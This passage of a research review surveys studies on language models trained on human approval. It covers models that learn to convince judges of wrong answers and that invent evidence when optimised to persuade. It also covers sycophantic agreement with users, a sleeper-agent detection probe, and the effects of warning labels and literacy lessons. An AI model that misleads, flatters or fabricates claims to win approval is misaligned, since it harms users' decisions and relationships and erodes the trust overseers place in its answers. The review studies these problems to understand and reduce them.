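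Examining the model's internal activity did not help catch the wrong programs either. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier built a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to catch a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe uses the difference in activity between answering yes and answering no when the model is asked whether it is a helpful AI. It scored 99.3 per cent at separating the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its good ones, on a measure where chance gives 50. Wen and colleagues tried to improve on the method but still did no better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model. This may be because a planted behaviour with a trigger leaves a distinct internal trace, while a model that has only become better at writing plausible code may have no internal signal that distinguishes its wrong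 programs.

### What a reader's acceptance is worth

A reader who has accepted an answer wants to know how likely it is to be right, and she cannot work that out from the false positive rate alone.

A reader judging 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong, might accept 80 of the right ones. (The even split and the 80 are assumptions for illustration.) At the judges' false positive rate before the model's task-specific training, she would also accept 41 wrong answers, so 80 of the 121 answers she accepted, or 66 per cent, would be right. At their rate after the training, she would accept 65 wrong answers, and 80 of 145, or 55 per cent, would be right. Accepting every answer would give 50 per cent, so the benefit of her judgement falls from 16 percentage points to 5. Her rejections also become less reliable, because the share of right answers among them rises from 25 to 36 per cent.

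In general, if a model is right with probability *c*, and a reader accepts a share *t* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, then

*probability that an accepted answer is right = c × t ÷ (c × t + (1 − c) × f)*

Her acceptance of an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by *t ÷ f*, which is 1.95 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. If this factor reaches 1, an answer she has read and accepted is no more likely to be right than one she hasn't read.

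Current assistants are right far more than half the time on many kinds of question. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, 2.6 per cent of the answers a user accepts are wrong at the lower false positive rate and 4.1 per cent at the higher one. She can still sensibly rely on the model, but mostly because of its record. Her own scrutiny used to cut the error rate roughly in half, from 5 per cent to 2.6, and now cuts it by less than a fifth.

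The 80 per cent figure probably makes the judges in the experiment look better than they were. Accepted right answers outnumber accepted wrong ones only when the model's accuracy is higher than the judges' error rate. After task-specific training, the judges' error rate was 58.5 per cent, and the reading model's accuracy on two-option questions had hardly risen from about 52 per cent. So an answer these judges accepted was, on average, more likely to be wrong than right.

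### A model trained on correctness

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded only correctness. The reading model had to choose the right option, and the programming model had to pass every test. Judges reviewed the results on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the stand-in rewards. So reinforcement learning itself does not seem to be what misled people.

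The reading half of this control is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model misled fewer people partly by convincing fewer people of anything. The reward did not encourage good explanations, so the model gave poor ones, which made judges more likely to answer "unsure", and that counted as rejection. The programming half is better evidence because the judges there became more confident and their confidence matched the facts more closely.

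### What the models and the reward could not see

Some obvious objections to the experiment are weaker than they seem. Rewarding programs for passing two easy tests is crude, but in a pilot study the judges wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's verdicts correlated with a judge's at 0.59, nearly as well as two judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The judges were hurried, but so are most people who read a chatbot's answer. Wen and colleagues had also screened out freelancers who blindly agreed with the model during a trial run. They did not test whether experts, or people with an hour to spare, would have been misled as often.

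Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found a more damaging problem when they tried to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that neither reward model for the reading task was given the story when scoring arguments about it. The model in training received only the beginning of the story, because the code cut the text off after 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to settle the question.

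Under those conditions a model can do little except guess and then argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code, the trained model answered about 98 per cent of questions with the same letter. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5 per cent of questions. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the set-up was closer to training a model to mislead than to standard RLHF.

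They then repeated the training in one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole story, which required switching to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that accepts longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to describe marks showing whether each quotation matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

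Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, since human judges also cannot check a long text in the time they have. Their paper does not discuss the omission, although an appendix table of the reward model's inputs leaves out the passage. Their control also counts a little against the strongest version of the criticism. A model rewarded for correctness did become more correct, presumably on the same shortened stories, so it was still possible to learn to answer better.

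Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the re-run does not show how far the corrected model would mislead people. They also did not re-run the other two settings. In the programming setting, they found a milder form of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read.

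I think the critique narrows what the reading result supports. The result still supports the claim that a model trained against a reward model that cannot check the facts gets better at convincing people who can hardly check them either, but not the claim that RLHF in general raises false positives by 24 points. That narrower claim covers a good deal of real use. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a contract he has not read, and then clicks thumbs-up, is in much the same position as the reward model that was not given the story. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues' numbers reveal much about training on the judgements of paid annotators.

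### Newer models that had the facts

More recent experiments avoid the problem of missing information, at least for the model in training, but they replace the human judges with other models.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined shopping assistants built on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In each test, a user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had a table that might show whether the cheapest option had it. A language model classified the assistants' claims. When the table showed that the feature was absent, Llama 3 claimed it was present 11.8 per cent of the time before RLHF and 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the table did not show whether the feature was present, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent.

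The formula for accepted answers also applies here, with the assistant's "yes" replacing the reader's acceptance. When a feature was present, Llama 3 correctly reported it 87.5 per cent of the time before training and 97.8 per cent afterwards. If half the products had the feature, a "yes" would be true 88 per cent of the time before training and 59 per cent afterwards. The table was in the prompt, so missing information does not explain the change. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options, and concluded that the main change was that its answers no longer matched that belief, rather than that the belief had become less accurate.

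Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained the newer models Qwen3 4B and 8B on criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model played the prosecutor, with the full list of evidence, and another language model played the juror. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting. When that probability started at 10 per cent, the models went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. They also invented more claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. This is an extreme case, because nobody trains an assistant purely to win arguments, but it shows that newer models with access to the facts can also behave this way.

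It is less clear that the newer models' invented claims were hard to catch. Wei and colleagues took invented claims from different points in training and asked various versions of the model whether each was true. Any given version recognised the later claims more easily than the earlier ones, so they had become more blatant. But the more training a version had received, the worse it was at recognising the same claims. When asked, the model could apparently identify some of the claims as false but not others. A probe that looks for signs of knowing deceit would miss the ones it couldn't identify, which may partly explain why the probe failed on Wen and colleagues' model.

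*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found the same trade-off when models competed for sales, votes and attention from simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Like the courtroom study, it measured how often models made false or misleading claims, not how often people believed them. The human evidence for a higher false positive rate therefore still comes from Wen and colleagues' experiment, which used 45 judges and two 7-billion-parameter models.

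Developers can reduce the inventions. In the Old Bailey experiment, honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's opinion, so the model did not have to lie to persuade. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few clean examples and a penalty for misleading ones. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. The penalty depends on a judge that can tell when a claim is invented. This is feasible in a trial with a fixed list of evidence, but it will be much harder when an assistant answers open questions, because no such list exists.

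## Experiments on whether users trust AI systems that agree with them

An assistant can please people by agreeing with them, without inventing evidence. People are often wary of human flatterers. If they were equally wary of assistants, they would rate sycophantic answers lower, and training on approval would partly correct the sycophancy it can encourage. Several recent experiments have tested whether users trust an assistant more or less when it agrees with them.

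### Advice about quarrels

The largest of these studies appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They used three collections of prompts:

- 3,027 ordinary requests for personal advice;
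- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is to blame in a dispute, all from cases in which they blamed the person who posted;
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

The models endorsed the user's conduct in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases and 47 per cent of the harmful ones. They endorsed it 48 per cent more often than humans did on ordinary advice, and 49 per cent more often overall, according to the paper's abstract.

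These comparisons are differences in percentage points, though most readers would probably take them as ratios. The paper's charts label each model's bar with its distance from the human rate, which was 39 per cent for ordinary advice and zero for the Reddit posts. A ratio to zero is undefined, so the 51 must be a difference. The overall 49 is roughly the average of the 48 for ordinary advice and the 51 for the Reddit posts, and Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* also says that the overall figure covers both. The models therefore endorsed about 87 per cent of the people who asked for ordinary advice, whereas a ratio would have given 58 per cent. The average partly reflects the choice of material, since the human rate on the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had blamed.

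At these rates, even a model that endorsed everyone who was in the right would also endorse 51 per cent of the people the forum blamed. Its endorsement could therefore at most double the odds that the user was in the right.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or criticised it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of a model. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other did not.

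| Effect of the sycophantic version, on seven-point scales | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own lives. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

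Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic version. They rated its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and reported 6 to 9 per cent more trust in it. They were also about 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. A developer who trained or tested a model on such ratings would favour the version that made people less willing to apologise.

Participants apparently could not tell which version was taking their side, since they called both objective equally often, according to Live Science. One reason Cheng and colleagues give is that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and used neutral, academic language instead. When a user asked whether he was wrong to lie to his girlfriend for two years about being unemployed, a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship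 beyond money. Some participants called sycophantic models "fair" or "honest" when the models had only echoed them. In the experiment that varied the stated source, sycophancy also swayed people more when they thought the adviser was objective. Careful users look for an even-handed manner, among other things, but here it did not help them distinguish advice that weighed both sides from advice that didn't.

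The difference in trust may partly reflect lower trust in AI that criticizes users, rather than greater trust in AI that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as endorsements. According to the study's 2025 preprint, they also deliberately asked live-chat participants for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. Such conflicts leave room for persuasion, so the effect on firmer convictions could be smaller.

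### One model with four sets of instructions

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) examined whether people trust an assistant more when it keeps to correct answers under pressure. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, four personas. They told the objective persona to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The mildly sycophantic persona supported the user and disagreed only gently. The strongly sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy. The default persona had no special instructions.

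| Persona | General knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy after repeated pressure | Took both sides of the same dispute | Gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% | +0.34 |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.24 |

The instructions hardly affected performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where the four personas scored within 1.3 points of one another. The personas differed more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. The size of the gap depends on how hard the user pushes. On a gentler test from Sharma and colleagues, where the user only questions the answer, the share of wrong changes ranged from 4.2 per cent for the objective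 persona to 15.4 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

The column on disputes comes from 1,591 pairs of stories that told the same conflict from opposite sides. The strongly sycophantic persona cleared both parties of blame in most pairs. The default model did so in about a quarter, so two people who separately asked it about their quarrel could each be told they were not to blame.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, the average trust rating was 3.73 for the objective persona and 4.26 for the default. The objective persona also scored lower than all three others on respect and satisfaction, although it was instructed to be respectful.

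The ratings show that a short, pleasant conversation gave participants no useful information about which persona would stick to the facts under pressure. Someone who chose an assistant by how much she trusted it after such a conversation would tend to pass over the one that best withstood pressure. The ratings do not show that people knowingly prefer falsehood, because participants discussed questions with no agreed answer and accuracy was tested separately, so they never saw a persona abandon a fact.

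Instructing the model to be more sycophantic than its default did not detectably increase users' respect, satisfaction or trust. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a difference of about a quarter of a point, but there was clearly no large increase. Perhaps this is because the default was already so agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time on a survey of opinions about language research, where 50 per cent would be neutral.

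Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37 per cent of discussions, whichever persona they had. They became less confident after 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6 per cent of those with the default. The difference in these rates across the personas fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested. On contested policy, some loss of confidence may mean that the discussion was useful.

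In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining that a shop had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with a persona's feedback. Users of the objective persona added about 15 words on average, against 9 with the default, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably. The emails were easy to write, and a language model graded them. Users rated the objective persona lower, and it did not lead to detectably better work on a task like this, so the case for preferring it depends on situations where mistakes have more serious consequences.

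### How true examples can mislead a rational reasoner

An agreeable assistant can also mislead someone who asks for evidence, even if everything it says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows why this can happen even to a person who reasons perfectly.

Their ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

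*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under A ÷ chance of the evidence under B)*

For example, a traveller thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a town has wet summers, with rain on 80 per cent of days, and a 40 per cent chance that it has drier ones, with rain on 40 per cent of days. Her odds on wet summers start at 1.5. Each rainy day she hears about doubles those odds, because rain is twice as likely if the town has wet summers, and each dry day she hears about divides them by three.

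In fact the summers are the drier kind. She asks an assistant for ten days from the weather records. If the assistant picks at random, about four of the ten are rainy, and her odds of a wet summer become 1.5 × 2⁴ ÷ 3⁶, or 0.03. She now thinks a wet summer is only 3 per cent likely, which is close to the truth. If the assistant instead picks real days from the records that fit her guess, about eight are rainy, her odds become 1.5 × 2⁸ ÷ 3², or 43, and she is wrongly 98 per cent sure of a wet summer.

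The traveller's mistake is to treat the days as a random sample. She does her sums correctly and has no wish to be proved right. If she knew that the assistant had chosen the days to match her guess, she would learn nothing from them and stay at 60 per cent.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations do not bring a group of people closer to the truth on average. If 100 travellers share the same initial evidence, and 60 guess wet summers and 40 dry ones, each becomes surer of her own guess. The average belief in wet summers stays at 60 per cent, but the travellers, who were all uncertain at first, are now split into two confident groups.

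Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. They showed 557 participants the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, an AI agent running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence, and the researchers varied how the agent chose it.

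| How the agent chose the next sequence | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To satisfy the rule but break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To satisfy both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, no instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary model behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who used it rarely found the rule and became slightly more confident, while five times as many found it when shown random sequences. Most people who saw random sequences also failed, but many had lost confidence in their wrong guess, so they were better calibrated than people who were sure of theirs.

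The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. The planned comparison between sequences that confirmed a guess and sequences that broke it found no significant difference in discovery rates (8.4 against 14.1 per cent). The discovery rate was lower with the default model than with the guess-breaking sequences, but the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. The default model's rate was clearly much lower than the rate with random sequences, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. More people in the random group also stopped before giving a final confidence rating (16.1 per cent, against 1.8 per cent in the group whose guesses the agent confirmed), and the most puzzled may have been the most likely to leave.

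Flattery does not seem to have caused the harm. In a fifth group, the agent praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 per cent found the rule, somewhat more than with the unmodified model. Batista and Griffiths list several possible explanations for the unmodified model's choice of matching examples, including training on approval and the possibility that the model treated a stated guess as something to illustrate. Whatever the cause, this behaviour is hard for a user to detect, because every sequence obeyed the rule and checking the examples one at a time would have revealed no errors.

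### When flattery becomes obvious

Two studies complicate the idea that agreement earns trust, because they found that trust falls once an assistant seems too eager to please.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had 1,003 people read about conflicts at work or in private life and rate an AI's replies. The replies had five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Affirmative replies supported the user politely and within limits, sycophantic replies took the user's side and praised them, and hyper-sycophantic replies glorified the user's point of view. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell as the praise grew, most clearly in conflicts at work. In conflicts in personal relationships, perceived warmth partly recovered when replies were hyper-sycophantic.

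The participants had help noticing the flattery that someone reading a single answer at home would not have. They could compare a series of replies, and for each one they answered six questions about sycophancy that prompted them to be suspicious, including whether the assistant was siding with them just to please them.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people each discuss self-driving cars with only one version of a GPT-4o assistant. Every version opened with a balanced overview. It then either kept presenting both sides or moved to the participant's position, and either complimented the participant or used a neutral, professional tone.

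When the assistant gave compliments, it seemed less authentic if it changed its position (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than if it kept to its balanced view (4.03). When its tone was neutral, the assistant that changed its position seemed more authentic (4.09) than the consistent one (3.71). Sun comments in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that shifts of opinion in a neutral tone are much harder to detect.

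These differences are under half a point, and the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The link to trust is also indirect, since Sun and Wang used a mediation analysis to estimate whether changing position affected trust through perceived authenticity. A second mediation analysis found that compliments raised trust by making the assistant feel more like a social presence, so compliments had opposing effects on trust. Oddly, participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary assistant 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. This makes it less convincing to explain the results by people noticing the flattery.

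### What would reconcile the findings

The results are consistent with each other if agreement and flattery are distinct and users penalise only flattery. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They asked people to read conversations between a chatbot and someone else and rate the chatbot. The ratings separated into three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. In two samples of about 290 people each, these components related to trust in different ways.

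| Component | Correlation with trust, first sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The near-zero correlations between agreement and trust probably mask a weak positive link, because chatbots that agreed uncritically also tended to seem obsequious (the correlations were 0.61 and 0.49). With obsequiousness held fixed, the partial correlation between agreement and trust, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.2 in both samples. If two chatbots seem equally obsequious, people tend to trust the one that agrees more slightly more than the other. However, the readers were judging flattery aimed at someone else, and people may be slower to notice flattery aimed at themselves.

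Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone supports the same conclusion. Sycophantic replies raised moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity) by about 0.6 of a point, but a warm, human-like tone reduced that gain by almost as much. If the 0.6 is the effect for machine-like replies, as is usual in this kind of regression, then sycophantic replies in a warm tone hardly raised moral trust at all. The estimate is imprecise, and the same pattern did not appear for trust in the adviser's competence.

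Some of the remaining conflict comes from the studies' different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, and Yu and Rau also found that participants trusted critical replies less than mildly supportive ones. Naveed and Fain's default persona may already have been near the point where more agreement stops increasing trust. If so, trust would rise as an assistant stops criticising, level off, and fall when the praise becomes conspicuous. Nobody has yet measured this whole range in one experiment. Such an experiment would need to vary agreement and tone separately, include a neutral reply, and give each participant one assistant without first asking about flattery.

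Even if this account is right, users' distrust of flattery gives them little protection. Conspicuous sycophancy, like that of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, tends to get caught. A developer who optimises for ratings has good reason to remove effusive praise but no reason to remove quiet agreement. In an example from Shapira and colleagues' theory, blatant flattery similarly disappeared while wrong answers increased.

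In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who believed a sycophantic reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced both groups about equally. This is a reason to doubt that warning labels would do much by themselves. A warm tone made no detectable difference to how far the reply changed people's view of their own conduct.

### What short studies of paid participants cannot show

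None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session. Participants in the rule-discovery task typically finished in 5.4 minutes, and those who discussed self-driving cars chatted for 5.8 minutes on average. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people said they would return, which is weaker evidence than whether they actually returned. The effects could grow as people come to rely on an assistant that always supports them, or fade once someone points out that it does this for everyone.

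The participants also had little opportunity to learn that an answer was wrong. Outside the laboratory, a traveller who has packed for rain finds out within a day or two that the town is dry, and may then trust the assistant less. Someone who was told that he need not apologise may never find out what an apology would have achieved. Sycophancy may therefore do more lasting damage to trust on questions where users soon discover the error, and to the users themselves where they don't, but these experiments cannot test that.

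The results are also limited because participants were paid, the researchers usually chose the topic, and little depended on the answer. Someone who consults an assistant after a real argument may want reassurance more than a paid volunteer does, while someone deciding on surgery may welcome disagreement. Most of the studies recruited English-speaking Americans, and Cheng and colleagues warn that people from other cultures may respond differently.

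The most important gap in these studies is that they don't show whether users rely on the assistant appropriately. A high trust rating is justified if the assistant is usually right, but most of the studies measured trust on questions with no correct answer. Batista and Griffiths used a task with a correct answer, but they measured people's confidence in their own guesses, not their trust in the agent. To find out whether agreement makes people accept more wrong answers, researchers would have to record which individual answers users accept, as Wen and colleagues did, while varying how much the assistant agrees with each user's existing beliefs.

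## Warning labels, and checks that users can make themselves

Participants in the experiments on quarrels could not tell which chatbot was taking their side, so an obvious remedy is to tell them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, with 2,610 adults who had been in a dispute, for example over leaving somebody out or interfering in someone else's business.

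Each participant spent eight turns discussing the dispute with the same chatbot, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Only the banner above the chat varied. One group saw no banner, and a second was told that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third was told that it was AI and might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. The fourth group saw the same warning, with the added statement that such responses had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

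### What the labels changed

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. Most participants presumably already knew they were talking to a machine. The other two labels had small effects. The table gives these as Cohen's *d* (the difference from the unlabelled group divided by the standard deviation), with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Label naming sycophancy | Label also naming its harms |
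|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to return | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Even the largest of these effects is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.18 means that about 57 per cent of the people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw one. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

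Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but not how far it influences them. Their evidence for this is stronger for willingness to repair than for belief in being in the right. The stronger label lowered perceived objectivity and belief in being right by similar amounts (0.11 and 0.09), although only the first result was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter, and that they would call a label ineffective only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit of 0.15 or more. The stronger label meets that test for repair, where the interval allows a benefit of at most 0.09, but not for belief in being right, where the interval reaches 0.20.

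A benefit of 0.20 standard deviations would still be modest. Ratings on a seven-point scale often have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points, so the benefit would be 0.3 to 0.4 of a point. In the *Science* study's live chats, sycophancy raised participants' belief that they were right by about one point. The comparison is rough because all four groups in the label experiment used the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment did not directly measure how much of the harm a label removes.

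### Why a warning might not help

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three explanations. Sycophancy may influence people by making them feel understood and cared for, a feeling that none of the labels reduced. People may accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them. Or a label may make people wrongly think they understand the system, and so rely on it more. They did not test any of these explanations. They cite two studies for the last one, but one of those, an experiment with Estonian students, is evidence against it, because the students who had read about ChatGPT's limitations followed its advice less.

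Missing information may also explain part of the result. The researchers had told the chatbot not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it. A label can make people discount what a chatbot tells them, but it cannot give them the other person's point of view. In the rainfall example, a warning would only have returned the traveller to her original estimate. Someone who felt sure they were right before the chat could likewise discount everything the chatbot said and still feel sure.

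Ibrahim and colleagues cite two bills as examples of proposals that assume labels help people resist undesirable influence: California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's S9051B, on features of AI companions that may be unsafe for minors. Their experiment is evidence against that assumption, particularly for a label that only identifies the chatbot as AI. It does not test whether such a label stops a lonely child from mistaking an AI companion for a person. That separate purpose may be reason enough to require one.

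The experiment also tested only one system prompt, one underlying model and one kind of conflict, and the participants were adults who used the chatbot once. A label might be more effective when users can act on it, for instance by looking up a fact.

### Short lessons in AI literacy

A short lesson can give users more information than a banner, but the evidence on such lessons is mixed. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 Estonian students in their last year of school worked on eight mathematical puzzles, each with a recommended solution from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

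The students who read the longer text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56 per cent for the others. With so few students, that difference could easily be chance, and a true reduction of 25 percentage points would also fit the data. The text had a clearer effect on the right recommendations. Its readers rejected 37 per cent of them, compared with 19 per cent for the others. Overall, the readers relied appropriately on 57 per cent of the recommendations and the others on 62.5 per cent.

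Readers of the longer text had become more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their acceptance of an answer multiplied the odds that it was right by 1.30 (the factor *t ÷ f*), compared with 1.45 for students who had read only the introduction. TRR 318, a research programme at Paderborn University, reports a similar result from two experiments in which people classified images with fallible AI advice. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

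Other results are more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which a five-minute text, or a reminder to verify the system's information, reduced both kinds of mistake. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop two days before the test. The pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using questions the researchers suggested or writing their own. Half of the suggested questions left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils accepted 52 per cent of these incomplete questions, while the other pupils accepted 67 per cent. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and had slightly higher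 final scores (11.4 out of 20, against 10.3).

The workshop had pupils practise judging answers and revising questions, which may be why it changed what they did. However, the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also did not teach or test spotting sycophancy or checking facts against outside sources.

It may be easier to teach people which questions not to ask. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults. A brief animation or set of images made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT about riskier health problems, while their willingness to ask about minor ones stayed the same. The trial measured only stated intentions, but the change was selective, unlike the general suspicion of the Estonian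 students.

### Asking neutrally

To do better than general suspicion, users need a way to tell which answers to believe. They can make some checks without knowing the weights, the data or the rewards.

The easiest check is to leave one's own opinion out of the question. The traveller can ask how many days it usually rains in July, rather than whether she is right that the summers are wet. If the question gives no hint of her guess, the assistant cannot fit its answer to it. In the experiments described earlier, models shifted towards opinions that users had stated. Starting a new conversation with memory switched off also helps, because a stored profile can also reveal the user's views.

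Neutral wording is harder in personal matters, because the user's account of events already contains their opinion. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for "social sycophancy", tested 11 models on 3,777 statements that rested on doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86 per cent of cases. The question "How should I cope with a partner who doesn't care?" assumes the point that most needs checking, even though it doesn't ask for agreement. Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting prompts in the third person, as if the dispute were somebody else's, but this and their other remedies had mixed success.

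### Telling the dispute from the other side

One answer to a personal question rarely shows whether the assistant would have supported anybody who asked, so *ELEPHANT* includes a test that compares a model's answers to both sides of the same conflict. Each of the test's 1,591 pairs starts with a Reddit post whose writer the forum's members judged not to be at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the viewpoint of the person who was at fault. The model receives the two versions separately and classifies each narrator as in the wrong or not. Its score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both narrators as not in the wrong, and the average for the 11 models was 48 per cent.

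The test does not require settling which moral standards are correct. A strict model and a lenient one may disagree about who was at fault, but when a dispute has a clear culprit, a model that applies its standards consistently should reach the same verdict whichever party tells the story. The test also does not require judging a reply's tone. *FIGS* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy without penalising empathy, notes that warmth raises *ELEPHANT*'s sycophancy scores for single replies, and that the paired test targets the problem more directly.

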